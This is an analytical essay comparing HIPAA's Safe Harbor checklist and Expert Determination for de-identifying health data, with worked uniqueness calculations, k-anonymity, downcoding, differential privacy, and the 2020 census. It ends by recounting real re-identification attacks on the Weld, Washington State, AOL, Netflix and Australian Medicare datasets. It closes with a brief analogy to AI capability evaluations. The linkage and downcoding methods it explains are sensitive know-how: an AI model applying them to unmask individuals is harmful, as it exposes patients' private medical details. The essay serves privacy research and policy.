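# Checklists and expert judgment as routes to compliance: the evidence from de-identified data and its bearing on AI capability evaluations

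## The two routes to compliance in US health privacy law

De-identification means changing data so that people can no longer readily link records to the individuals they describe. Health organisations in the United States depend on it to use medical records for purposes beyond a patient's own care, such as comparing treatments or studying the effects of a policy. The Privacy Rule, a federal regulation under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), limits what they may do with identifiable records. It binds "covered entities" (health plans, health care clearinghouses, and providers that handle transactions such as billing electronically) and the contractors that process data for them.

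A covered entity can show that its data are de-identified in two ways. Under Safe Harbor, which is a checklist, it removes 18 kinds of identifier and must not actually know that the remaining data could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, which relies on judgment, a qualified person finds and documents that the risk of identification is very small. Both routes date from December 2000. Since then, anyone trying to re-identify patients (to link a de-identified record correctly to a name) has gained far more personal data and far better software for searching it. The rule's history is therefore a long natural experiment in which kind of requirement keeps protecting people as a threat grows. Companies and governments now face the same choice between checklists and expert judgment when they decide whether an AI model is dangerous.

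### The standard, and what follows from meeting it

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed the Privacy Rule in November 1999, received more than 52,000 public comments and issued the final version on 28 December 2000. The provision on de-identification is in section 164.514 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*. Under paragraph (a), health information is not "individually identifiable" if it does not identify anyone and there is "no reasonable basis to believe" that someone could use it to do so. Paragraph (b) gives the only two routes by which a covered entity can meet this standard.

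A good deal hangs on passing this test. Once data meet the standard, as HHS explains in its guidance on de-identification, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts what anyone does with them. The holder may publish them or hand them on, with or without a contract. The department also has no power to stop a recipient outside the health system from linking them to other data, as HHS conceded in the preamble to the 2000 rule. So the check happens once, before release, and the law has no mechanism for calling data back afterwards. (A hospital that needs exact dates or full ZIP codes for research can instead share a "limited data set" under an agreement not to identify anybody, but those data stay under the law's protection.)

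### Safe Harbor

Safe Harbor requires the removal of 18 kinds of identifier, 15 of which point to a person more or less directly. These 15 are names; telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses; Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers; vehicle and device identifiers; web and IP addresses; biometrics such as fingerprints; and full-face photographs. The rule also covers the identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members, but not those of the treating doctor, whose name may stay in.

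The rules for place and time are more detailed. A covered entity must delete every geographic unit smaller than a state, except that it may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code, the five-digit US postcode, if all the ZIP codes sharing those digits together hold more than 20,000 people on current census figures. Otherwise, it must replace those digits with 000. It may keep only the year of any date tied to the patient, such as birth, admission, discharge or death. It may keep ages up to 89 but must group all older patients as "90 or older". It must also change any year of birth that would reveal an age over 89. In an example from HHS, a patient born in 1910 and treated in 2010 is recorded as born "on or before 1920".

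The eighteenth item is a catch-all for any other unique number, characteristic or code. It would cover a job title such as president of the state university. Even after deleting all the listed items, the covered entity must have no "actual knowledge" that someone could use the remaining information, alone or with other information, to identify a patient. The 1999 proposal was stricter, requiring that the organisation have "no reason to believe" this was possible. HHS changed the wording to give organisations more certainty, and it interprets "actual knowledge" narrowly.

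Sex, race, ethnicity, marital status, age in years and medical content are not on the list. The risk to a patient depends on how many of these details one record contains, and HHS knew this when it chose the figure of 20,000. Its reasoning appears in the law firm Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, which reprints the department's commentary. The Census Bureau released individual records only for areas of at least 100,000 people, but in its simulations, enlarging an area beyond a certain size no longer reduced the share of unique records. That size was about 20,000 people for records with six demographic variables, 50,000 for ten and 80,000 for fifteen. HHS chose the lowest of these because it believed few demographic variables would remain after the other deletions. It expected that about 4% of records, on average, would still be unique on six census variables.

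That was a forecast about what datasets would contain, and the department also had less reassuring figures. In a National Center for Health Statistics simulation with nine variables, about a quarter of sampled records were uniquely identifiable in a population of 25,000. Dropping occupation, which HHS thought less likely to appear in health data, reduced the share to about 10%. By contrast, HHS cites an estimate that year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code together uniquely identify only about 0.04% of US residents, compared with more than half for full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. The deletions plainly provide a lot of protection where a record holds only those three details, but the list does not limit how many other details a record may hold.

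### Expert Determination

The other route rests on one long sentence in the regulation, and most of its phrases leave something for the expert to settle.

The expert must have "appropriate knowledge of and experience with" accepted statistical and scientific methods for de-identifying information. No degree or licence automatically qualifies someone. According to HHS, people may gain the expertise through various combinations of education and experience, in statistics, mathematics or another science. The covered entity chooses the expert, but in an enforcement case the department's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) would review the person's professional experience and training, and whether they had de-identified health data before.

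The expert must find that the risk of re-identification is "very small", but the regulation doesn't give a numerical threshold. HHS considered setting one, and the commentary that Bricker Graydon reprints mentions a probability below 0.01 as an example, but the department concluded that it was "premature to assign mathematical precision to the 'art' of de-identification". The expert therefore sets the acceptable level for each dataset and its circumstances, so the same table might be acceptable for one recipient but not another.

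Experts measuring the risk of re-identification often have to make assumptions where they lack figures. HHS describes a dataset containing one 25-year-old man from a region where five such men live. Without population statistics, the expert assumes he is the only one in the region and recommends deleting his record. This assumption overstates the risk, so the error protects the patient's privacy.

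The expert must assess the risk that a person could be identified from the data "alone or in combination with other reasonably available information", which means considering what other information exists and who can get it. HHS suggests asking whether a detail stays constant for a person (as a birth date does, but a blood glucose reading does not), whether it appears anywhere alongside names, and how far it distinguishes the person from others. The price of the other information also matters. At the time of the guidance, the list of registered voters was free in North Carolina and cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same health data could carry more risk in North Carolina. What is reasonably available also changes over time, and an expert must take a new source of named data into account as soon as it comes on the market, without any amendment to the regulation.

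The expert has to consider only whether an "anticipated recipient" could identify people in the data. An expert may therefore approve two versions for different purposes, one with detailed geography and approximate ages and the other with broad geography and exact ages, provided that nobody can merge them. This test suits a hospital sending data to a known research group. It is less suited to later sharing, because the group is free to pass de-identified data to somebody the expert never considered. An expert can close that gap by including a contract among the conditions, as the 2000 preamble suggested, but the regulation does not require one.

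Finally, the expert must document the methods and results that justify the finding. The covered entity keeps this record and shows it to OCR on request. It does not have to file anything in advance, wait for approval or publish the analysis. OCR's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) set out these expectations twelve years after the rule.

### Four patients through both routes

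The guidance includes a table of four invented patients, which is small enough to de-identify by hand under each route. The expert's version below is one that HHS worked out. The Safe Harbor version comes from applying the list, assuming that both three-digit ZIP code areas hold more than 20,000 people.

| Diagnosis | Original age, sex, ZIP code | After Safe Harbor | After one possible expert treatment |
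|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 15, male, 00000 | 15, male, 000 | Under 30, sex removed, 0000* |
| Influenza | 21, female, 00001 | 21, female, 000 | Under 30, sex removed, 0000* |
| Broken arm | 36, male, 10000 | 36, male, 100 | Over 30, sex removed, 1000* |
| Acid reflux | 91, female, 10001 | 90 or older, female, 100 | Over 30, sex removed, 1000* |

The original contains no names but is far from anonymous. Age, sex and ZIP code are quasi-identifiers, details that identify no one alone but can do so in combination. Someone with a second source that lists the same details alongside names, such as a voter register, can match the two and learn a person's diagnosis. This is called a linkage attack, and the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used one in the 1990s to identify the hospital record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts. According to HHS, such an attack requires a record that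 stands out from others, a source with names, and a way to relate the two. A voter register could not be used to identify the 15-year-old, who is too young to be on it.

Safe Harbor alters the ZIP codes and one age. All four rows still differ from one another, so the protection comes from the number of people outside the table who match each row. An area of 20,000 people would ordinarily contain a hundred or more men aged 36, and nobody could tell from a voter register which of them broke an arm. But a neighbour might already know that a particular man of 36 attended this hospital in the period the table covers. If the table lists every patient from that period, the neighbour can identify the man's row because it is the only one that fits him.

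The expert's version blocks that inference. Each row now has the same age band and ZIP prefix as another row, so the neighbour learns only that the man had a broken arm or acid reflux. The table has k-anonymity, which means that every record shares its quasi-identifiers with at least k minus 1 others. Here k is 2, a value HHS uses only as an illustration, and it prescribes no value for k. The table is also less useful, because a researcher can no longer compare the sexes and one age band covers both a man of 36 and a woman of 91.

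Neither table would pass the other route's test. The expert's table keeps four digits of the ZIP code, which Safe Harbor forbids, while the Safe Harbor table contains four unique rows and so fails even 2-anonymity. An expert may keep a detail that the list bans if the rest of the record protects well enough against identification, and may remove one that the list permits, so the expert's route is not simply the checklist plus extra care.

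### Why HHS kept both

Several commenters on the 1999 proposal wanted a single method, either the accepted standards of statisticians for everybody or the removal of only direct identifiers, which would keep birth dates and ZIP codes. A few argued that no individual record can ever be truly de-identified, given the voter and driving-licence lists already on sale. HHS rejected all these positions. It judged that removing only direct identifiers would often leave people identifiable, and that demanding zero risk went beyond the statute, which was meant to balance risk and usefulness. It also judged that requiring sophisticated statistical analysis before every release would overburden "less sophisticated covered entities" while only slightly reducing an already small risk.

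A clinic without a statistician could follow the list. The commentary in Bricker Graydon describes the aim as minimum burden and maximum certainty, through an "easily followed, cook book approach". Organisations that had the expertise, or could pay for it, could use the statistical route to keep details that the list would have removed. Many researchers had complained about losing those details, though HHS remarked in 2002 that its critics had said little about whether the statistical route could meet their needs.

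The two routes never fully separated checklist from judgment. Safe Harbor includes a catch-all item, an actual-knowledge clause and a population test whose results can change with each census. In 2000, HHS approved two documents as starting points for experts: a government report on statistical methods and the *Checklist on Disclosure Potential of Proposed Data Releases*. It also promised to update this guidance as technology and public data changed.

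### Rules, standards and the effect of change

Legal theorists call the first kind of requirement a rule and the second a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) compared their costs. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to decide its content beforehand, but it is easier to apply. A standard leaves more of that work to everyone who later has to interpret it. People are also more likely to comply when they can easily learn what the law requires.

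Kaplow's later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), distinguishes rules from standards only by when the law's content is decided. A law that lists the hazardous substances nobody may release into the water is a rule, while a law that bans releasing "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide afterwards which those are is a standard. The distinction doesn't depend on how detailed the law is. A tax code is a set of rules, and it makes much finer distinctions than a jury would if asked what tax someone ought to pay. The choice between a rule and a standard depends mostly on how often the law will apply. Thousands of dry cleaners dispose of the same fluids, so it makes sense to study those fluids once and publish the result, whereas studying a chemical that hardly anyone uses may never be worthwhile.

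Whether a rule is worth its extra cost depends partly on how fast circumstances change. A rule pays for itself if n × d × T is greater than F, where F is the extra cost of writing a rule rather than a standard, d is the saving each time somebody applies the rule instead, n is the number of applications a year, and T is the number of years before circumstances make the rule's content wrong. With invented figures, a list that costs an extra $10 million to draw up and saves $20,000 per dataset breaks even after 500 datasets, or five years at 100 a year. If attackers' abilities make the list obsolete in two and a half years, it has to be applied to 200 datasets a year to break even. Faster change therefore favours standards, and does so soonest for unusual kinds of data that few organisations release.

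This does not mean that standards will work better than rules. Kaplow points out that lawmakers can revise rules, and that tax and environmental rules change often. The prospect of revision reduces a rule's value but does not eliminate it. A standard can change without formal amendment, but people then find it harder to predict what it requires. The greater problem arises when nobody revises a rule. The rule stays cheap to apply and clear, so organisations keep complying with confidence even though the danger it was written for has changed. There is some reason to expect this, because the regulator bears the cost of rewriting while others benefit, and Kaplow cites work suggesting that regulators may give more weight to their own costs than to private ones.

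Expert Determination also differs from the standards in Kaplow's main examples, in which a court supplies the content after the event. The expert decides before the data are released, as an official does when granting a licence, and Kaplow notes that the contrast between early and late decisions loses much of its force in such cases. This implies that new releases under Safe Harbor should grow riskier as attackers improve, until HHS amends the list. New releases under Expert Determination should hold up better, but only if experts keep their assumptions about attackers up to date. An expert who reuses an old threat model is in effect applying a fixed rule that has become outdated. For data already in circulation, the choice of route does not affect how the risk changes over time, because neither route can alter files that other people hold.

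Developers and governments face the same choice when they decide whether an AI model needs stronger protection before release. Much of their evidence comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Testers might ask a model to break into computer systems or solve practical virology problems, and count its successes. A company can set a score in advance that triggers safeguards, much as a hospital follows the checklist of 18 identifiers. Or it can have specialists weigh the scores alongside everything else they know, including who is likely to use the model and with what other tools, and record their finding about the risk. Change is a bigger problem here than in health data. A released table of patient data stays the same while attackers get better at identifying the patients, but AI developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so a test that separated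 safe models from dangerous ones last year may not do so now.

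## What the mathematics shows about lists, experts' models and formal guarantees

Safe Harbor and Expert Determination both protect patients by ensuring that each record could belong to enough different people. A patient loses this protection if he or she is unique, meaning that nobody else in the population shares the same combination of quasi-identifiers. The share of unique people depends mainly on the population's size and the number of combinations the file's fields allow. Safe Harbor's population minimum controls the population's size but not the number of combinations.

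### A worked example

A file might cover an area of 20,000 people, right at the limit, and give each patient's year of birth and sex. About 90 birth years and two sexes make 180 possible combinations, or cells, so the average cell holds 111 people. If the file also includes three fields that the list does not mention, such as occupation group, first language and type of insurance, and each has ten possible values, the number of cells rises to 180 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 180,000, which is nine for every resident.

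Assume that people spread evenly over the cells and independently of one another. A given person is unique if all the other 19,999 land in different cells. With 180,000 cells, the probability of that is (1 − 1/180,000) to the power 19,999, which is very close to exp(−20,000/180,000), or 0.9. (Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.)

| Fields in the file | Cells | Average people per cell | Chance that a person is unique |
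|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year and sex | 180 | 111 | Practically zero |
| One more field of ten values | 1,800 | 11 | About 0.001% |
| Two more | 18,000 | 1.1 | 33% |
| Three more | 180,000 | 0.11 | 89% |

All four files satisfy the list. Adding only three fields raises the share of people who are unique from almost none to almost all, and most of the increase happens between the first added field and the third.

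Real people are spread unevenly across the cells, since there are fewer men of 89 than men of 30 and occupation varies with age. This makes a few people unique even in the first file, and it lowers the share who are unique in the last file because people cluster in the common cells. The true figures would therefore be closer together than those in the table. But each added field with ten values still divides the average number of people per cell by ten, while the 20,000 figure does not change. To average 111 people per cell across 180,000 cells, the area would need 20 million residents, about as many as New York State.

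### Estimates for the United States

The best-known estimate concerns details that Safe Harbor removes. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, calculated that 87% of Americans probably had a unique combination of full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Using 1990 census data, she compared the number of residents in each of eight age bands in a ZIP code with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. The band from 19 to 24, for example, allows 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a ZIP code had more residents in a band than possible combinations, she counted none of them as unique, and otherwise she counted them all.

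Some of her cases show that an area's total population can be a poor guide to whether its residents are hidden. ZIP code 01701 had 65,001 residents, the most in Massachusetts, but she counted only those aged 19 to 44 as numerous enough to be hidden. The ZIP code of the state university at Stony Brook, New York, had only 5,418 residents, but its students were hidden because 4,666 of the residents were between 19 and 24.

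Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, obtained lower figures for the same three details: 61% in 1990 and 63% in 2000. For 2000 he had counts by sex and single year of age in 33,233 ZIP code areas. He assumed that births fall evenly across the year and worked out how many people of each age and sex would have a birthday to themselves. Golle could not explain the gap with Sweeney's result, though he suspected that the 1990 tables were too coarse. Her all-or-nothing rule is probably part of the reason. If exactly 4,380 people spread at random over 4,380 combinations, only about 37% of them are alone in their cell, yet the rule counts all of them as unique. (It errs the other way just above the limit, where it counts nobody.)

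The share of people who are unique falls quickly as the details get coarser, and this matters more than the disagreement. Golle found that five-digit ZIP code and sex singled out 63% of people when combined with full date of birth, 4.2% with month and year, and 0.2% with year alone. Widening the area to a three-digit ZIP code lowers the share to 0.04%, according to HHS, which credits the figure to Sweeney's 2007 testimony. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, responded to a later study by Sweeney in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, arguing that her work with birth date, ZIP code and sex was not an indictment of de-identification as such.

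The residual risk also varies by state. Benitez and Malin (2010), in *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule*, applied Golle's method to each state, assuming that a Safe Harbor file gives year of birth, sex, race and no location finer than the state. Between 0.01% and 0.25% of a state's population was unique on those fields. For a limited data set with county and full date of birth, the range was 10% to 60%. One national list therefore leaves patients in some states about 25 times as exposed as patients in others, even with only three such fields.

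Medical files usually hold more than three fields, and the assumption of an even spread becomes less accurate as fields are added, because personal details are correlated (married people tend to be older, for instance). Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, dropped that assumption. They fitted a Gaussian copula, a statistical model of how common each value of each field is and how strongly each pair of fields is related, and used it to estimate p, the probability that a randomly chosen person has a given combination of values. In a population of n people, someone with that combination is unique with probability (1 − p) to the power n − 1. The worked example uses the same formula, with p set to one divided by the number of cells.

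The team checked the model on 210 test populations in which they could count the unique people directly. Even when they fitted it to a 1% sample, its estimate of the unique share was off by only about four percentage points on average. Applied to census samples for Massachusetts, the model estimated that 99.98% of people were unique on 15 demographic attributes. This figure does not apply to Safe Harbor files, because the paper's examples include full birth dates and ZIP codes. But it does confirm, without assuming an even spread, that a moderate number of ordinary details is enough to single out nearly everybody.

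### From a unique record to a name

A unique record stays anonymous until someone links it to a name, and most uniqueness estimates assume an attacker who has the relevant details, with names, for the entire population. Benitez and Malin instead modelled an attacker who had to use the voter lists that each state made available in 2008. The estimated risk fell in many states, to zero in some, and the cost ranged from nothing to $17,000 per person identified.

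A match may also be false, but an attacker can estimate how likely it is to be right. Rocher and colleagues imagine an insurer that publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 customers in California. An employer finds exactly one record with an employee's sex, birth date and ZIP code. The insurer can answer that the record may belong to one of the 99,000 customers it left out, and companies and statisticians have made this argument against published attacks. When the researchers' model put a person's chance of being unique above 95%, however, it was wrong less than 7% of the time on average.

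The chance that a match is correct can be higher than the chance that the person is unique, because an attacker may guess correctly among people who share the same details. If three people share a combination, an attacker who picks one at random is right a third of the time. Rocher and colleagues calculated that William Weld, the governor whose hospital record Sweeney identified, had a 58% chance of being unique on the three details she used, while her match had a 77% chance of being correct. Adding the number of his children, five, would have raised that chance to 99.8%.

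For the worked example, the same calculation also gives the chance that a match is correct, which is closer to what an expert has to judge. That chance is (1 − exp(−m))/m, where m is the average number of people per cell. With birth year and sex alone, it is 0.9%, just under the 0.01 (1%) that HHS once mentioned as an example of a very small risk. Adding one more field raises it to 9%, a second to 60% and a third to 95%. The second row of the table looks much worse by this measure than by uniqueness, since almost nobody in that file is unique but an attacker with a full list of names would still be right one time in eleven.

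### What an expert's model can and cannot supply

HHS accepts such calculations as a basis for Expert Determination and suggests census figures as one source for them. But an expert often lacks data on the whole population and has to estimate the risk from the file itself. *Estimating the re-identification risk of clinical data sets* (2012) compared four formulas for this estimate by simulating an attacker on six datasets, three of them confidential clinical ones. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* (2022) describes a newer method, which builds an artificial population from the file, draws a sample from it, and computes how often an attacker who matched the sample to the population would be right.

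These models can accurately estimate how likely a match is for a given set of quasi-identifiers, but the expert has to choose the set. In the worked example, an expert who believes attackers can learn only birth year and sex reports a risk of 0.9%. Using the same file and formula, an expert who believes they can also learn occupation, language and insurance reports 95%. The choice depends on what people post online, what data brokers sell and what neighbours know, so no formula applied to the file can settle it. If occupation and language later become easy to find next to names, the correct figure rises from 0.9% to 60%, but an expert who does not notice will keep reporting 0.9%.

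### Why treating every field as identifying is not enough

An expert could try to avoid choosing which fields are quasi-identifiers by treating every field as one, but Cohen (2022) proves in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* that this defense can fail. The reasoning behind it is that k-anonymity would make each record identical to at least k − 1 others, so no new database could separate them. Cohen identifies this reasoning as the unexamined core of the approach.

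His smallest example has four people and two facts about each.

| Person | Old (original) | Rich (original) | Old (released) | Rich (released) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hidden |
| 2 | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Hidden |
| 4 | No | No | No | No |

The released table is 2-anonymous, because each row is identical to one other. It also hides as little as possible, and a reader who knows this can work out what was hidden. If both old people had been rich, or neither, their rows would already have matched and nothing would have needed hiding, so exactly one of them is rich. The reader can reconstruct all four original records, though not their order, and two of those records are unique. The four patients in the HHS guidance illustrate the same leak. If the expert removed sex only where necessary, each pair must contain one man and one woman, and each does.

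This attack, which Cohen calls downcoding, applies to methods that are both hierarchical and minimal. A hierarchical method replaces values with broader ones from a fixed scheme, such as 91011, then 9101\*, then 910\*\* for a ZIP code. A minimal method never broadens a value further than it must to preserve k-anonymity. Cohen proves that for every k of 2 or more, there are kinds of data, and schemes for broadening them, that leave every such method open to attack. In one version of the theorem, the attacker almost certainly recovers detail in three-eighths of the fields for a fixed fraction of the records. In another, the attacker recovers every field of every record, and Cohen can construct the data to make the probability of this as close to 1 as he likes. The attacker needs only the release, the value of k, the scheme and a general idea of how such data are distributed, with no outside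 information about any individual.

One of his constructions extends the trick with four people to a group of ten, with k also set at 10 and many measurements for each person. Nine people always fall in a narrow range around the group's centre, while the tenth varies more and falls outside that range about half the time. A minimal method can publish the narrow range for all ten on each measurement where the tenth person is inside it, but must publish a wider range on the rest. The attacker concludes that nine people were always in the narrow range and that the tenth was outside it exactly where the published range is wide. With enough measurements, that pattern describes one person very specifically.

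It is less clear how much this should worry a hospital. Cohen proves that vulnerable data exist by constructing datasets with many fields for the purpose. He had not tried the attack on real de-identification software, and as far as he knew, none of the seven free packages he lists guarantees minimality. The theorem does not cover methods that hide somewhat more than they need to, or that hide things at random. Cohen replies that the first construction is fairly natural, and that an analyst who sorts people into groups of about k before generalising might produce something like it. He still seems right on the more basic point that if k-anonymity protects one dataset and fails on another, its protection depends on how the data are distributed. An expert who relies on the value of k alone has left that distribution out of the argument.

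### A guarantee that does not depend on the attacker

Downcoding does not work against differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change what a data release reveals. It is a property of the procedure that produces the release, and the procedure has to include some randomness. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and let S be any set of possible outputs. A procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every S,

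Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The data holder chooses ε (epsilon). When ε is zero, the output cannot depend on anybody's data, so it is useless. Larger values allow more accuracy and more leakage.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have HIV. Changing one patient's record changes the count by at most one. The hospital can satisfy the definition by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. With ε at 1, the published number is off by one on average, and by more than five less than 1% of the time. That hardly affects a count of 4,000 but can badly distort a count of three.

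Suppose an attacker already knows every record except one and thinks there is a 1% chance that the remaining patient has HIV, which is odds of 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, seeing the published number multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in the inequality, which is at most exp(1), or 2.718. The new odds are at most 2.718 to 99, so the attacker's estimate can rise to only about 2.7%. The limit would be 60% with ε at 5 and 99.6% with ε at 10.

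The inequality has no term for the attacker's skill, computing power or other data, so it still holds if any of them improves. The attacker in the example already had all the other records. Any software run on the published number, now or in twenty years, has only that number to work with, and the same limit applies to what anyone can infer from its output about whether this patient's record shows HIV. The risk figures for k-anonymous files, by contrast, depend on assumptions about which details an attacker has, and those assumptions can stop being true.

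Differential privacy's guarantee weakens if the data holder publishes more about the same people, but at a known rate. Two releases with ε at 1 have a combined ε of at most 2. Two k-anonymous releases have no such limit and can expose people completely when somebody combines them. Cohen found a failure of this kind in a real release of student records. Differential privacy also does not prevent inferences from general findings. If published statistics show that smoking causes lung cancer, an attacker can infer that a known smoker is at higher risk, whether or not that person was in the data. The guarantee also fails if programmers implement the noise badly. Researchers cannot get one row for each actual patient, since a differentially private release consists of noisy statistics or artificial records.

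### Choosing epsilon: the 2020 census

No theorem gives the right value of ε. HIPAA does not mention differential privacy, and an expert who used it would still have to decide which ε makes the risk "very small". The 2020 US census shows how much can depend on that decision.

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy after an experiment on its own 2010 results. Its staff reconstructed individual records from the published tables and linked them to commercial data that included names. They confirmed the identities of 52 million people, about 17% of the population. For the 2020 figures that states use to draw electoral districts, the Bureau published exact state population totals and added noise to the counts for smaller areas. Data users complained that trial versions were too inaccurate, and the Bureau raised ε from 12.2 in an April 2021 trial file to 19.61 in the final release that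 August.

Since exp(19.61) is about 330 million, the inequality at that setting would allow a 1% suspicion to rise to near certainty. This is a worst case for all the tables taken together, and the Bureau used a variant of the definition that tracks the total more closely, so the actual leakage could be far smaller. But the formal guarantee cannot establish this when ε is so large. The Bureau has to support the claim as an expert would for any other method, by trying attacks and judging the results.

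Some data users questioned whether the 2010 tables had put anyone at real risk. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), the demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper simulated random guesses about who lived on each block. They found that most of the Bureau's reported matches would have occurred by chance, and compared its experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. John Abowd and colleagues responded in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023) with a test that was harder to pass by guessing. On blocks they could reconstruct perfectly, they looked at the 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block. Guessing the most common one is always wrong for these people, but the reconstructed records were right 95% of the time.

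That is good evidence that the old tables exposed some people, and those people belonged to local minorities. It does not show that 19.61 was a better choice than 12.2 or 30. To choose among them, the Bureau had to weigh errors in small towns' population counts against a risk to individuals that it could measure only by experiment.

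## Attacks on real datasets, and which rules those datasets had met

Since the 1990s, researchers and journalists have put names to records in many datasets that their publishers considered anonymous. An attack is weak evidence against Safe Harbor or Expert Determination unless somebody had applied one of them, or something as strict, before releasing the data. Nobody had done so in the best-known cases, although people often cite such attacks as proof that de-identification fails.

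### Five well-known attacks

In the mid-1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, gave researchers hospital data on about 135,000 people. The commission had deleted names and addresses but kept full birth dates, sex and five-digit ZIP codes. Sweeney found Governor Weld's record in this file by matching it to the Cambridge voter list, which she had bought for $20. Weld was the only man on the list with his birth date and ZIP code.

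Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, disputed how much the voter list had proved. The list held 54,805 names in a city of roughly 99,000 people, so an unregistered man could have shared Weld's details. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in the ZIP code, and the chance that none of the other 173 had Weld's birthday is (364/365)¹⁷³, or 62%. This is probably too low, because the list had already ruled out the registered men. Barth-Jones estimates that about 35% of the city's adults were missing from the list. If the same share of men aged 50 was missing, only about 61 of them could have shared Weld's birthday, and the chance that none did rises to about 85%.

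Barth-Jones's stronger point is that anyone holding the hospital data could have found and confirmed Weld's record from press reports, without a voter list. Weld had collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and the press reported which hospital he went to, when he left and that he had influenza. Barth-Jones takes this as a reason not to generalise from a governor to ordinary patients. He also calculates that if the data had given only Weld's year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code, as Safe Harbor requires, about 7,300 men would have matched. That would prevent identification from the voter list but not necessarily from press reports, since Safe Harbor lets a hospital keep the diagnosis, the patient's age and the year of treatment.

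Washington State used to charge $50 for a file of every hospital stay in a given year. In *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data*, Sweeney (2013) tried to find people in the 2011 file, which had 648,384 records. She collected local news stories about hospitalisations, mostly after road accidents and assaults, and found 81 people treated in the state. A public-records service supplied their ZIP codes and dates of birth. A program then compared each person's age, sex, ZIP code, hospital, month of admission and type of injury with the file, and accepted a match only if exactly one record fitted.

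It matched 35 of the 81, or 43%. A reporter reached eight of those people, and all eight matches were correct. This is a small sample, and a method that was right only 70% of the time would still get all eight right about once in seventeen tries. (A table in *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* gives the verified rate as 23%, or 8 of 35, because it counts everyone the reporter did not reach as unverified.) Ten of the 35 records contained potentially sensitive details such as venereal disease or drug dependency, although most of those patients had been in road accidents.

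HIPAA does not cover data that states collect under their own laws. Washington's file included five-digit ZIP codes, ages in months and the month of discharge. All three helped the attack, and Safe Harbor would have removed them. Sweeney reports in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* that the state later limited the fields that the attack had used.

AOL and Netflix had released a different kind of data, long histories of what people did. In 2006 AOL, an internet company, published the search queries of about 657,000 users. It had replaced their usernames with numbers but left the queries unchanged. One woman's queries included her town and her own name, and *New York Times* reporters traced her and confirmed the match with her. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) calls re-identification from such queries "somewhat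 trivial".

Netflix published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers so that contestants could try to improve its recommendations. It removed names and may have altered a few ratings. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, assumed an attacker who knows a few films that a subscriber rated and roughly when. Their program scores every record by how well it fits what the attacker knows, then picks the best match if the fit is good enough. It works even when dates are off by two weeks and some ratings are wrong, because most subscribers have no similar record in the file. Two to eight ratings are usually enough to identify a subscriber's record.

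"Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets" compared Netflix's de-identified ratings with reviews that people had posted publicly on IMDb, and reported two matches among 50 reviewers. Nobody confirmed either match. The Netflix file included the dates of ratings, so it would have failed Safe Harbor. The attack is relevant to health data mainly because its method needs no list of quasi-identifiers. Any rating the attacker knows helps to identify a subscriber, and what attackers know differs from one subscriber to the next.

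Medical bills have the same structure as film ratings. In August 2016 Australia's health department published up to thirty years of bills from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and from the equivalent scheme for medicines. The bills covered 10% of the population, about 2.9 million people. The department had done more than the other publishers to protect the data. It encrypted the identity numbers of patients and doctors, gave only year of birth, sex and state, deleted some rare events, and shifted every date at random by up to two weeks.

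Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017), in *Health Data in an Open World*, first broke the encryption of the doctors' numbers, and the department took the file down. They then showed that patients could be found without any decryption. Teague looked for her own record. Of the 17,310 women in the file born in her year, 59 had given birth in the years when two of her children were born, and 23 of those were in her state. None matched her children's exact birthdays, even allowing for the two-week shift. She was not in the sample, but if she had been, a few facts of the kind found in a short biography would have singled her out.

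The team next looked for public figures, using children's birthdays, footballers' injuries and politicians' reported operations. Of 43 searches, seven produced a unique match, and the researchers think three or four of those were right. They checked the matches by using national counts of each billing code to estimate how likely a coincidence was, without contacting anyone, and found at least one mistake. A senator's tuberculosis test had seemed rare enough to identify him, but the counts showed four such tests in his age group and state at the time.

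Blurring the dates more would have reduced the risk only gradually. Over 55,000 mothers in the file had a unique combination of their own birth year and their children's birth dates. Shifting the dates by up to four weeks instead of two would have left 30,000 unique, and shifting them by up to 90 days would have left more than 9,000. Safe Harbor removes everything but the year, but the oldest mothers would still have been unique on their year of birth and the year they gave birth, both of which it allows.

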